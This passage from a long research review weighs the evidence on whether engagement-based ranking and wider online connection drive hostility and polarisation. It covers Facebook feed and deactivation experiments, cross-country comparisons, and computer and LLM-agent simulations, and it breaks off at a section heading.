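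His argument would explain why experiments that change people's feeds for a few months can find little effect on political attitudes even if ranking does harm. Both groups read posts by authors who have spent years adapting to the ranking. Switching a reader to a chronological feed reorders the posts but doesn't change how the authors write.

Small effects on what people post could matter if they accumulate. Suppose one post in ten is hostile, and the odds that a post is hostile rise by 3 per cent with each round of posting and feedback, a figure taken from the top of Brady's range. After 30 rounds, 21 per cent of posts are hostile. If each round's gain is a tenth smaller than the one before, the share levels off at about 13 per cent. Brady and colleagues found that feedback had less effect on people who had been tweeting for longer, which favours the lower figure. The calculation is only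 an illustration, but it shows that the supply argument depends on whether users keep learning from feedback. Daily data on individual users can't settle whether they do so over a decade.

The mix of posts can also change without anyone learning to post differently, if hostile accounts gain followers and income while others lose interest. Van Bavel describes something like this on X. He says rage-bait accounts have replaced celebrities such as LeBron James and Taylor Swift as the most engaging, and that payments to authors make it possible to earn a living from such posts. *Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, presents an economic model of the wider loop. Users' clicks and shares determine how visible a post is, which in turn determines what later users can click and share. In the model, giving more weight to likes and reshares amplifies misinformation and polarisation.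 This shows that the loop can work this way if the model's assumptions about users hold, but not how strong it is on any real platform.

Clementson's article is a commentary with no new measurements, so the claim needs evidence that ranking has changed the supply. The available evidence points partly to other causes. In *The event-driven nature of online political hostility*, Rasmussen and Petersen (2023) tracked hostility on Twitter through the American election year of 2020 and traced every major shift to an event outside the platform. These events also drew in people not previously disposed to hostility. Twitter contributed, because users in the most hostile and like-minded networks magnified the events. One year is too short to reveal a slow drift, but if hostility rises and falls mainly with the news, a researcher who compares two dates can easily attribute to ranking a change that political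 events caused.

Another question is whether platforms make people hostile or only make hostile people easier to see. *Social media users experience more political hostility*, a survey of many countries, found that people strongly driven by status are hostile both online and face to face, and that users meet more hostility in less equal and less democratic countries. The survey is descriptive and relies on self-reports, but its findings fit badly with the idea that likes turn ordinary users into aggressors. They fit better with the idea that platforms give an existing hostile minority a larger audience.

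### Perceived norms

The argument about norms also starts with a minority that has a large audience. Van Bavel (2026), in *Beware the Funhouse Mirror*, argues that Facebook works like a distorting mirror at a fair, because a small number of extreme voices dominate the discussion. He is replying to a Facebook vice-president who said in 2020 that the site held up a mirror to society. The Sustainable Media Center reports Van Bavel's figure that about 10 per cent of accounts in the United States produce 97 per cent of political posts. On those numbers, the average account in that tenth writes nearly 300 times as many political posts as the average account in the rest. He adds that the people who write these posts come from the political extremes, and that the more extreme they are, the more hostile they tend to be. People with moderate views seldom post them, so readers conclude that the country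 is hopelessly divided.

Much of this distortion would exist without ranking. If a tenth of the accounts write nearly all the political posts, their posts will also fill a chronological feed. Ranking adds to the problem only if it gives those accounts a larger share of the feed than their share of posts, and figures on who posts cannot show whether it does.

Lee and colleagues found that Americans greatly overestimate how many social media users post abuse. A vicious comment therefore looks like ordinary conduct to many readers who would have good reason to see it as unusual if they knew the true share.

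Readers also misjudge individual posts. For *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked people who had posted political tweets how outraged they had been, and asked observers to judge that outrage from the text. PsyPost's *People systematically overperceive the level of moral outrage expressed in political tweets* (2023) gives the numbers as 333 posters and 650 observers. The observers saw more outrage than the posters reported. They did not overestimate happiness, so the error isn't a general tendency to read too much feeling into text. The overestimate of outrage was larger among people who spent more time learning about politics on social media.

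In two further experiments, Brady and his colleagues connected these misjudgements to norms. They showed people feeds made either from tweets whose outrage observers had greatly overestimated or from tweets that observers had judged more accurately. People who saw the overestimated tweets thought that the whole network was angrier and that its members found outrage more appropriate, disliked the other side more and held more extreme views. Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, reanalysed the data, corrected an error that duplicated some observations in the first three studies, and reproduced all the reported effects.

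The cause of the gap between authors and observers is less certain. Authors may write more angrily than they feel, in which case readers understand the text correctly and misjudge only the person. In an interview carried by Nordot, Brady said that early data suggest this cannot explain the whole effect, but that the study was not designed to separate exaggeration by authors from misreading by readers. The distinction matters less for norms, because a reader who mistakes exaggerated anger for real anger still overestimates how angry other people are.

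The remaining step in the argument is that false beliefs about others change people's own behaviour. In *Amplification of emotion on social media*, a commentary on the 2023 experiments, Goldenberg and Willer explain how this could happen. People's emotional reactions tend to move towards what they believe others feel. If they overestimate the anger around them, they adjust to a level that nobody started from, and their posts then raise the next reader's estimate. People also seem to prefer the company of peers who express stronger outrage, which would concentrate the effect. The best direct evidence that people act on such beliefs is the first choice participants made in Brady's 2021 experiments, when they posted outrage after only seeing it. But they made that choice in an invented network, within minutes of seeing the outrage. Nobody has yet followed real users long enough to see whether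 mistaken beliefs about the public, or correcting them, change how they treat opponents in daily life.

### Long-run trends in toxicity

Avalle and colleagues (2024) compared online conversations across platforms and three decades and found similar patterns of toxicity throughout. If engagement-based ranking had been teaching people to be hostile and making hostility seem normal, conversations on today's platforms should be nastier than those on older ones without it. The finding is a serious problem for the claim that such ranking created online abuse. It suggests that people who argue with strangers in writing behave in much the same way whatever software they use.

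Defenders of the ranking argument can reply that toxicity per conversation and exposure to toxicity are different quantities. In a hypothetical set of ten conversations of 100 comments each, nine contain two toxic comments and the tenth contains 32, so 5 per cent of all comments are toxic. If readers divide their reading evenly among the conversations, 5 per cent of what they read is toxic. If a ranking algorithm sends half of all reading to the tenth conversation, the figure rises to 17 per cent, but a study of the conversations would find no change. Even a constant level of abuse can reach many more people as more users join and recommendations spread quarrels beyond the groups where they began. *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users* notes that hateful posts can be influential even where they make up a small share of the total.

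This reply works for the claim about perceived norms, which depends on what people see. Clementson's claim about supply is much harder to defend this way. If it is right, authors should write differently, and stable toxicity is evidence that on this measure they have not. His supporters could still argue that toxicity is the wrong measure. The post about Biden's "brain freeze" contains no abuse that would drive someone out of a discussion, yet it is the kind of partisan mockery that Rathje and colleagues found people sharing. To test the supply claim properly, researchers would have to measure contempt for the other side over the same decades, and compare platforms that introduced engagement-based ranking with others that did not.

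## The case that the effects are small and the main causes lie elsewhere

Many political scientists and economists accept that abuse and falsehood circulate on social media, but doubt that either has had much effect on people's political attitudes. Their view belongs to what *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* calls the "minimal effects" tradition in communication research. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a review in *Nature* by Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), is the fullest recent statement of it. They dispute three common beliefs: that the average user sees a lot of false and extremist material, that algorithms are the main reason people see it, and that social media is a primary cause of wider problems such as polarisation. They include Haidt's essays among their examples of writing that goes beyond the evidence.

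### Who sees false and extreme posts

Budak and colleagues complain that public debate cites large numbers without the totals needed to put them in proportion. Posts by Russian trolls reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election, a figure newspapers widely repeated. These posts made up 0.004 per cent of what Americans saw in their news feeds, or one post in 25,000. Someone who saw 267 posts a day, the average for users with an ordinary feed in a 2020 Facebook experiment, would see a troll's post about once every three months.

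Most people see less dubious and extremist content than the average, because a small minority sees most of it. One per cent of Twitter users accounted for 80 per cent of exposures to links from dubious websites around the 2016 US election, so the average person in that group saw nearly 400 times as many as the average person outside it. On YouTube, 6.3 per cent of users accounted for 79.8 per cent of exposure to extremist channels in the second half of 2020. Data on public sharing can overstate how much fake news people read, because most reading is private. Fake news sites received 7 per cent of clicks on links publicly shared at least 100 times, but only 2.5 per cent of clicks in representative data.

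According to Budak and colleagues, the heaviest consumers of extremist material mostly seek it out. Americans who watch extremist channels on YouTube are more likely to have expressed hostile sexism and racial resentment beforehand, and many arrive through subscriptions or links from other sites. Only 0.4 per cent of YouTube's recommendations led to a video from an extremist channel. When the far-right network Parler went offline after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, its users moved to similar sites and overall consumption of fringe material did not noticeably fall. In another study, bots trained on real people's YouTube histories followed the site's recommendations and watched less partisan material than the people did. This is the most direct evidence that demand matters, though Budak and colleagues acknowledge that past recommendations also shape what people want, which makes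 the two hard to separate.

Low exposure to false and extremist posts does not show that hostile posts have little effect. Budak and colleagues explicitly exclude the effects of "divisive content" on polarisation from their review of exposure. A post can mock opponents without being false news or extremist propaganda, and ordinary incivility is much more common than either. In the 2020 experiment, Facebook's software classed 3.15 per cent of the 267 daily posts as uncivil, or about eight a day.

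Material seen mostly by a few people can also do harm if they are the ones likely to act on it. Budak and colleagues agree, and want platforms and researchers to measure exposure among these heavy consumers as well as among typical users. Their claim is about mass opinion, and the best way to test it is to change what large numbers of people see.

### Three changes to the feed in 2020

Academics and Meta employees ran such tests together during the 2020 American presidential election. They randomly altered the feeds of consenting users for three months and surveyed them about politics. Meta paid for the project but had no power to block publication. The academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and they registered their plans before they had the data.

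Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment to test the idea of the echo chamber, in which people hear mostly from their own side. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, they first measured how common this was among American adults on Facebook. The median user got 50.4 per cent of posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7 per cent from the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their posts from like-minded sources. Most of these posts were not about politics, since political posts made up only 6.9 per cent of the median user's feed.

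Nyhan and colleagues then ranked like-minded sources lower for about half of 23,377 participants, from 24 September to 23 December. Such sources supplied 36.2 per cent of the posts these participants saw, against 53.7 per cent in the control group. Sources from the other side supplied 27.9 per cent, against 20.7 per cent in the control group, and sources on neither side made up the rest of the difference. Participants also became more likely to react to, comment on or share the like-minded posts they did see, which fits the claim that people seek out agreeable material.

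The experiment found no detectable change in any of the eight measures of political attitudes, which included affective polarisation, extremity of views and belief in false claims. Within the sample, it could have detected a change in affective polarisation as small as 0.019 SD, which is less than one year of the long-run American rise (about 0.021 SD a year). The estimates that Nyhan and colleagues weighted to represent Facebook users in general are less precise. Across the eight measures, they rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more, equivalent to nearly six years of that rise.

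This is strong evidence that echo chambers do not quickly cause polarisation. It is weaker evidence about the effect of hostile posts, because the treatment reduced the number of uncivil posts participants saw by only 1.24 a day, leaving about seven.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested the ranking algorithm more directly by switching a large sample of Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On both platforms they saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, while on Facebook they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends. After three months, their political attitudes did not differ measurably from those of users who had kept the algorithm.

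Some of those changes in the feed could have cancelled each other out. If uncivil and political posts both increase dislike of the other party, a feed with fewer of one and more of the other might leave that dislike unchanged. The experiment measures the effect of replacing a company's algorithm with a chronological feed, and does not isolate the effect of ranking hostile posts highly. Reducing the time people spend on a feed also changes more than the order of its posts.

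In the third experiment, the researchers removed all reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds. Resharing can spread a post far beyond its author's followers, so a feed without reshares contains less viral material. Reshares "amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions", according to the paper's title, as listed in Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*.

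### The emergency changes and the limits of three months

Meta made emergency changes to its ranking algorithm around the election to hold back misinformation, and Bagchi and colleagues objected in 2024 that these changes were in place during the chronological-feed experiment. For part of the experiment, the control group therefore saw less misinformation than Facebook users did at other times, which could make the algorithm look better than it normally was.

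Random assignment still makes the comparison valid for the algorithm in use in those months. The objection is that the result may not apply to other times, and it most weakens the finding that the algorithm showed people fewer posts from untrustworthy sources than a chronological feed did. It matters less for the like-minded experiment, because both groups had the emergency changes and their feeds still differed greatly in their sources. But if the changes removed the most inflammatory posts from everyone's feed, all three experiments tested a less inflammatory Facebook than the one its critics had described.

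Even without the emergency changes, a null result over three months would only make a large, rapid effect on attitudes unlikely, at least for consenting American adults during a presidential campaign, when most had already heard a great deal about both parties. It would not measure the effects of years of earlier use, as Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge. They add that reducing like-minded posts might not undo the harm that increasing them would cause, and that they avoided testing an increase for ethical reasons. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* describes an experiment in which effects persisted after people left the algorithmic feed, so switching an algorithm off could fail to reveal its influence.

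The long-term effect depends on whether small effects last. Suppose an algorithm raises polarisation by 0.01 SD every three months, too little for the like-minded experiment to detect. If nothing fades, the total after ten years is 0.4 SD, or about nineteen years of the American trend. If half of the accumulated effect fades every three months, the total never exceeds 0.02 SD, or about one year of the trend. Budak and colleagues expect a total closer to the lower figure for most people, because persuasion studies find that attitude changes tend to decay quickly. That argument is weaker for heavy users, whose feeds renew the effect every day. Experiments on individuals may also miss a platform's effects on society as a whole.

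### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

Deactivation experiments test the effect of the whole platform, rather than just the order of posts, by paying people to close their accounts for a while. Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow ran the best-known early one before the 2018 American midterm elections, with 2,897 participants and a break of about a month. In *The Political Economy of Social Media*, Campante, Durante and Tesei interpret its result as a sign that social media may have contributed to the rise of polarisation.

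In the 2018 experiment, leaving Facebook reduced polarisation on political issues by 0.10 standard deviations. Affective polarisation fell by 0.06 standard deviations, which was too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size. The experiment is therefore better evidence that Facebook moved people's opinions on policy apart than that it made them dislike each other.

Two years later a larger team repeated the exercise as part of the Meta project. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than fifteen minutes a day on the platform. They offered 27 per cent of them $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the election. The rest, the control group, got $25 to stay away for the first week only, so that both groups went through the same procedure.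 The comparison therefore covers the remaining five weeks. The larger payment cut the share who logged in on a given day by about 83 per cent relative to the control group.

Affective polarisation fell by 0.031 SD among people who left Facebook and by 0.030 SD among those who left Instagram. Neither result was statistically significant at the threshold the team had set in advance to account for testing many outcomes. Issue polarisation did not change, and the team could rule out an effect larger than 0.04 SD, so the main finding of 2018 did not replicate. Allcott and colleagues suggest the results may differ because people encounter a lot of politics during a presidential election whether or not they use Facebook, or because the two surveys asked about different issues.

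Both sides can use the 0.03 SD figure. It is less than 4 per cent of the American rise since 1978, which supports the view that the main causes lie elsewhere. But it also equals about a year and a half of that rise, after only five weeks off the platforms, and the estimates for the two platforms are close. If the effect is real and grows with a longer absence, it is not small. If it reflects a brief rest from arguments, it would probably disappear soon after people returned. A follow-up survey in December found no significant effect, but the original estimate was so small that this is weak evidence that the effect faded.

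People who left Facebook also knew less about recent news (by 0.098 standard deviations) and took less part in politics (by 0.167 standard deviations), mainly because they posted less about politics and signed fewer online petitions. They may have believed fewer false stories, though that result was uncertain. Political participation is part of social cohesion, so a platform could weaken one part of cohesion while supporting another.

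The people in these experiments were unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and only 52,821 agreed to take part and were willing to leave for the money offered. People who would not give up Facebook for $150 might respond differently to leaving it. Participants' friends also stayed on the platform, as did the politicians and journalists whom participants followed elsewhere.

### Deactivation outside the United States

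The clearest result from elsewhere comes from *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting* (Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues, 2021). The researchers asked some participants in Bosnia and Herzegovina to leave Facebook for a week in July 2019, around the annual commemoration of the Srebrenica genocide. In line with the usual fear about social media, they expected those who left to feel more warmly towards other ethnic groups. Among the 353 people who finished, those who left instead reported regard for other groups that was 0.24 standard deviations lower than among those who stayed.

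Asimovic and colleagues found the effect almost entirely in towns where one ethnic group predominated. People who left Facebook spent more time with family and friends, who in those towns would mostly have belonged to their own group. Facebook may have been one of the few places where they met people from other groups. If so, the platform provided bridging ties that support cohesion, and the effect of leaving it depends on whom people spend time with offline.

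The explanation is plausible but tentative. The team had not planned the comparison between towns, and splitting a sample of 353 leaves small groups. More people also dropped out after learning that they would have to leave Facebook than after learning that they could stay. *Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting* (Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker, 2023) reports that a repeat of the experiment in Cyprus could not rule out the possibility of no effect. *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, FORRT's entry in a database of replications, records the outcome as mixed.

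In *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (2024), Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues studied 2,246 Facebook users in France during the 2022 presidential election and offered about half of them €80 to deactivate their accounts. Deactivation had almost no effect on users' feelings towards rival parties, people of the opposite ideology, or citizens of North African and other African backgrounds. The survey company monitored the accounts, but only a little over a third of the people asked to deactivate said they had not checked their feed at all. If those answers are right, the experiment underestimates the effect of a complete break.

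Arceneaux and colleagues also combined their result with those from Bosnia and the two American elections, and found an average effect on polarisation centred on zero. But the American experiments measured dislike between parties, the Bosnian one measured regard between ethnic groups, and the estimates had opposite signs. The average would also be near zero if a platform slightly worsened one kind of relationship and improved another.

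Much political talk outside rich countries takes place in messaging apps, which have no ranked feed. *Misinformation Exposure Beyond Traditional Feeds* describes an experiment that reduced people's use of WhatsApp before Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Participants saw fewer false rumours, but their beliefs and level of polarisation changed little. The result agrees with the American ones, and any effect WhatsApp does have on polarisation cannot come from a ranking algorithm.

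A much larger test is under way. In *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*, Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025) planned to have more than 8,000 people in 23 countries cut their social media use for two weeks, with data collection running through 2026. They will measure attitudes between groups and exposure to online hostility, and compare countries by income, inequality and strength of democracy. *Nature* accepted the study in principle before the main data collection, so publication does not depend on the results. The researchers have withheld their pilot results because they want other people to predict the outcome.

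Budak and colleagues expect more harm outside the United States and Western Europe. In 2020 Facebook spent 3.2 million hours on work against misleading content, only 13 per cent of it for countries outside the United States. It offered its services in 110 languages but had people reviewing posts in 70. The reassuring experiments mostly come from places where the platforms make the most effort and where people have many other sources of news.

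### Age groups and countries

Short experiments cannot explain four decades of growing dislike, so Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro studied long-run trends among groups of Americans. They found that polarisation had risen most among those least likely to use the internet and social media, and more among people over 65 than among adults under 40. If social media were the main cause, it should have risen most among the young.

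Their comparison of countries raises a similar difficulty, because internet use spread throughout the wealthy democracies, yet affective polarisation rose steeply in the United States and fell in half of the countries they studied. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, 28 years into the period from 1978 to 2020, so it cannot have started the American rise, though it could have helped to sustain it.

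These comparisons are strong evidence against social media being the main cause, but they do not show that its effect is small. Suppose that television adds 12 degrees to the thermometer gap of older people and 4 to that of younger people, while social media adds 1 and 5. The gap then grows by 13 degrees among older people and only 9 among younger people, yet social media causes more than half of the younger group's increase. Social media's effect can also differ between countries. A feed that rewards attacks on opponents may do more harm where two parties compete for sole power than where several must govern together, so countries with similar internet use can have different trends.

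Those who think the main causes lie elsewhere point to politicians and the traditional news media. Television still dominates Americans' news consumption, and fake news websites account for about 0.1 per cent of the media they consume when television is included. Budak and colleagues argue that politicians and journalists often spread falsehoods to much larger audiences than the original posts reach. They also cite surveys that followed the same people over time, in which affective polarisation predicted later media use but media use did not predict later polarisation.

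But politicians and journalists use social media too. Budak and colleagues accept that its growth as a source of news could lead publishers to produce more sensational or partisan material. Facebook's researchers reported that this happened after the 2018 ranking change. A retired viewer who has never had a Facebook account may then watch a television item that an editor chose because the story was popular on Facebook. In a comparison of age groups, any effect on that viewer would count as evidence that social media was not responsible.

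## The case that connection itself divides people and network effects keep them there

Some researchers regard ranking as a secondary cause of division. They argue that a platform where very large numbers of people can see and answer one another would divide them however it ordered their posts, and that they would find it hard to leave because everyone they know is there. The evidence for the claim about division comes mainly from computer models, while the claim about leaving rests mainly on an experiment with real money.

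### Sorting into two camps

The best-known version of this argument is in *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* (2022) by Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam. He argues that social media divides people by connecting them with strangers outside their local circle. He rejects the theory that echo chambers cause polarisation, because researchers have found few of them on the big platforms, where people seem to meet more political opponents than they do offline.

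He describes this division as sorting, in which separate disagreements line up with party. He told Hendrix (2022), in *Model Suggests Digital Media Contributing to “Maelstrom” of Societal Division*, that he drew on the sociologist Coser's idea that every society has conflicts, and that in a stable society they cut across each other. Two people who vote for different parties but support the same football team are sometimes on the same side, which helps them understand each other. The trouble begins when a person's car or team reveals how they vote. The University of Amsterdam's *Social media polarize politics for a different reason than you might think* (2022) gives the example of a Mississippi Republican who has more in common with a Mississippi Democrat than with a Texas Republican. Once the Mississippi Republican deals with people from everywhere, he starts to think of himself simply as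 a Republican.

Törnberg tested the idea with a computer model. Komuro (2025), in *The impact of digital media-driven affective polarisation on epidemic dynamics*, reuses it to study disease, and his version works like this:

1. The program gives each agent, or simulated person, a party that never changes and a random opinion on each of several topics.
2. It picks one agent and assembles a set of possible contacts. Some are the agent's neighbours in the network and the rest come from anywhere. The share from anywhere represents the influence of digital media.
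3. The agent chooses one contact from the set, with a preference for agents of the same party and with similar opinions. Sociologists call this preference homophily.
4. The agent copies one of the contact's opinions on which the two differ.

The program repeats the last three steps many times, 50,000 in Komuro's runs with 1,000 agents. Every exchange makes an agent more like the contact it copies, so agents never react against opponents, but the parties' opinions can still diverge. When most contacts are local, agents repeatedly copy the same few neighbours, including some from the other party, and each district settles on opinions that its Republicans and Democrats partly share. When contacts come from everywhere, agents mostly choose members of their own party, and opinions spread through the whole party regardless of place.

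In the model, polarisation is the average agreement between members of the same party minus the average agreement between members of different parties. Suppose two large towns of equal size are each half Republican and half Democrat, and everyone in one town likes hunting while everyone in the other dislikes it. Two people chosen at random have an even chance of agreeing, whether or not they share a party, so polarisation is 0. If all Republicans come to like hunting and all Democrats come to dislike it, polarisation rises to 1. Half of all pairs still disagree, but every disagreement is now between a Republican and a Democrat.

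The result depends on strong homophily. Komuro's version has five topics and counts a shared party as equal to two shared opinions, so the similarity of two agents is:

similarity = (shared opinions + 2 if they share a party) / 7

The chance of choosing a contact is proportional to this similarity raised to the 32nd power. Suppose an agent can choose between a member of its own party who shares two of its opinions (similarity 4/7) and an opponent who shares three (3/7). The odds that it chooses the party member are about 10,000 to 1. Without the exponent, they would be 4 to 3. Törnberg found that more distant contact speeds up polarisation only when homophily is above a critical level. Determining whether real users are above that level requires data from outside the model.

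The agents also have no feelings. Törnberg measures their agreement and relies on other research to argue that sorted opinions lead to dislike. *Modeling the emergence of affective polarization in the social media society*, an earlier paper, cites evidence from social psychology that people quickly divide into "us" and "them" over trivial shared characteristics. If so, a society that adds cars and football teams to its party differences gives people more cues for recognising opponents.

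Among these studies, the best direct test of sorting gives it limited support. *Audience capture, selective exposure, affective assimilation or ideological sorting?* (Malkamäki and Gronow, 2026) examined how Finnish Twitter users posted and commented on news articles between 2015 and 2023. The communities that formed around particular issues lined up only weakly with the political blocs, though they converged over time. Törnberg would expect that convergence, but the sorting was still far from complete after eight years on a national network. Finland has many parties, and its mainstream media do not systematically take their sides, so two opposed camps may form more slowly there than in the United States.

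Affective polarisation fell in half of the democracies that Boxell and colleagues compared. Such differences between countries are a problem for any theory that blames connection in general. Törnberg answers that political systems differ in how well they contain conflict, and he names Switzerland as one that contains it well. This is plausible, but it makes politics at least as important as the platforms.

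Törnberg's mechanism requires a local circle that contains both camps, which wider contact then breaks up. The Bosnian experiment also seems to contradict him, because people who left Facebook felt colder towards other ethnic groups, but that effect appeared mainly in towns dominated by one group, where there was no local mixture to break up.

Other models also link connection to division, but through different mechanisms. Pham, Redner and colleagues (2025), in *Polarisation in increasingly connected societies*, make people's involvement in an issue central to how they form opinions, and aim to show that such a society polarises more as its members become more connected. In many older models, by contrast, polarisation arises because groups stop interacting. Allmis and Merlino (2023) model users who produce different kinds of content and choose whom to follow. In their model, how hard it is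 to form links affects how polarised the network becomes, even without algorithmic bias. Together, these models show that several sets of assumptions can lead from connection to division, but they do not establish which set, if any, describes Facebook.

Törnberg still thinks algorithms are partly to blame, and told Hendrix that platforms competing for attention highlight the strongest disagreements between the parties they bring together. He also doubts that science can settle whether social media causes polarisation, because nobody can observe the same society without social media. He does not want a return to the 1950s, when American politics was calmer partly because questions about some people's basic rights were kept off the agenda.

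### A simulated platform

Törnberg's agents hold opinions but cannot read or write posts. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a small platform with 500 simulated users that could do both, driven by the large language model GPT-4o-mini. Each user had the age, income, religion, party and interests of a real respondent to the American National Election Studies, plus an occupation and hobbies invented by the model. Over 10,000 steps, the program repeatedly picked a random user, who could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow somebody. The model chose each action based on the user's biography and the posts the user was shown.

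Three familiar problems appeared. About 92 per cent of follows stayed within the same political group, judging by the average score on the index that Larooij and Törnberg used. Attention was also very concentrated. The top tenth of users had 75 to 80 per cent of all followers, and a tenth of the posts received 90 per cent of the reposts. Finally, more partisan users had slightly more followers and reposts, but this pattern was weak. The correlation between partisanship and followers was 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in followers, and in one of the five runs the correlation was almost zero.

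Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms, but their basic platform had a simple one. It showed each user ten posts, five from accounts they followed and five popular posts from accounts they did not. Unlike X's algorithm, it did not personalise the selection, but it favoured posts that had already attracted reposts. One of the six remedies they tried is a fairer test of a platform without ranking by engagement, because it showed posts from accounts the user did not follow in chronological order.

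| Remedy | Like-minded clusters | Concentration of attention | Advantage of partisan users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show strangers' newest posts first | No reduction | Fell sharply | Grew |
| Favour strangers' posts with few reposts | No measurable change | Fell somewhat | No measurable change |
| Show more posts from the other party | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Favour posts that score high for empathy and reasoning | Weakened slightly | Rose slightly | Shrank substantially |
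| Hide repost and follower counts | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Hide biographies when users decide whom to follow | Little change | Rose slightly | Little change |

When posts were shown newest first, the most-followed user had an average of 56 followers, compared with 203 on the basic platform, so most of the extreme concentration of followers depended on ranking by popularity. The like-minded clusters persisted, however, and the advantage of partisan users grew. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when the posts around them are bland.

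They attribute what remains to a loop between reposting and following. People repost what provokes a reaction, their followers see it, and some of them follow its author. Emotional choices about what to share therefore determine who becomes visible later, even without an algorithm. This would explain why showing users more posts from the other party achieved so little, since they went on engaging with their own side. Favouring empathetic and reasoned posts did the most to reduce the clustering, but it only raised the share of follows that crossed political lines from about 8 to 13 per cent. This remedy scored the text of posts and did not check whether people who usually disagree both approved of them, as bridging-based ranking does.

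Hiding the counts had the unintended effect of making users follow and repost more, apparently because they had been using follower numbers to decide who was worth their attention.

The main objection is that a language model may reproduce its training data rather than the way people behave. Asked to act as a Republican of a certain age and religion, it may behave like a written stereotype, which would follow its party more reliably than a real person who joined the platform for football and recipes. In the 2020 Facebook data, political posts made up only about 7 per cent of the median user's feed, while the simulated users had little but news stories to write about. Much of the text about how partisans behave online also comes from platforms that already ranked posts by engagement, so the simulation may reflect the effects of ranking algorithms even though it leaves them out.

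Larooij and Törnberg repeated the basic simulation with two other language models and got the same general patterns. The result is therefore less likely to be a quirk of GPT-4o-mini, though models trained on similar text can share biases. They acknowledge that their agents are black boxes with possible social biases, that such simulations are even harder to check against real data than older kinds, and that the findings are a starting point. They also applied every remedy in a more extreme form than a company would accept, and treat the results as the most each could achieve. That limit applies only within the simulation, since real people might respond more strongly than the agents did, or not at all.

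*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) gives such simulations a more modest role, as a cheap way to compare several remedies before trying them on people. Tests with real users need special software, volunteers and often a platform's permission, which companies increasingly refuse. A simulation only has to rank the remedies roughly correctly to be useful for this comparison, whereas it would have to reproduce how people behave to establish that the structure of social media causes division.

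### More friends and sudden change

In *Why more social interactions lead to more polarization in societies* (2025), Thurner, Hofer and Korbel make a different claim, about close friends. According to the Complexity Science Hub's *Researchers find possible cause for increasing polarization* (2025), they combined 30 surveys of more than 57,000 people in Europe and the United States and found that the average number of close friends rose from 2.2 in 2000 to 4.1 in 2024. Most of the increase came around 2008, as Facebook and smartphones were spreading.

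They used American data from the Pew Research Center to measure polarisation. Between 1999 and 2017, the share of people with consistently liberal views rose from 14 to 31 per cent, and the share with consistently conservative views rose from 6 to 16 per cent. Together, the two groups grew from a fifth of the public to nearly half. These figures measure whether people's opinions fit one party's programme, so they are closer to Törnberg's sorting than to the feeling thermometer.

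A mathematical model connects the two trends by combining homophily with social balance, the tendency for people to get on with their friends' friends and fall out with their friends' enemies. When people have few ties, these tendencies have only local effects. Above a critical number of ties, which Thurner and his colleagues put between three and four close friends, the whole network abruptly splits into hostile groups. Physicists call this kind of change a phase transition, as when water freezes. If a few influencers act in step, the change is more gradual but starts at a lower number of ties.

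Thurner also offers an everyday explanation, which is that people become less tolerant as they have more friends to fall back on. Somebody with two friends will put up with a lot to keep them, while somebody with five can drop one who becomes difficult.

The weakest part of the case is the claimed rise in close friendships. *More social interactions, more polarization?* (2026), a letter in the journal that published the study, is subtitled "The evidence is not there". Science in Poland reports that sociologists have questioned whether people really gained close friends, and describes a later model that replaces close friends with a growing number of loose acquaintances. Differences in status, such as between an influencer and a follower, matter more in these weaker relationships. The later model seems to describe social media better, because most new contacts there are not close friends.

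Even if the friendship figures are right, two trends that rise in the same years may have separate causes. A sudden transition around 2008 might explain why Americans' opinions became more consistent, but it cannot explain why their dislike of the other party had already been growing for three decades.

If societies do have critical points, undoing a change may not undo its effects. Macy and colleagues (2021) explored this with a model of a legislature whose members move closer to those they agree with and away from those they disagree with, depending on how much disagreement they tolerate and how strongly they identify with their party. RPI's *The Tipping Point for Legislative Polarization* explains that reducing these pressures sometimes reverses the division, but in other cases "no recovery is possible". Suppose the members stay undivided as intolerance rises from 2 to 6 on some scale,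 then split into blocs at 7. Lowering it to 6 again may leave the blocs intact. They may break up only when it falls to 2, or never. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis.

The model also includes a common threat, such as a pandemic, which may no longer reunite the two sides beyond the tipping point, and that point is hard to predict. A legislature is much smaller than a social network and its members negotiate face to face, so the numbers from one do not apply to the other.

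For social media, hysteresis would be another reason why short experiments that remove the suspected cause might find no effect. But such experiments can't easily disprove a theory that predicts no improvement when the cause is removed. Its supporters need evidence of what happens when the cause is introduced, such as division rising sharply in places soon after people became more connected, but not in similar places that were not yet connected.

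### What students would pay for everyone to leave

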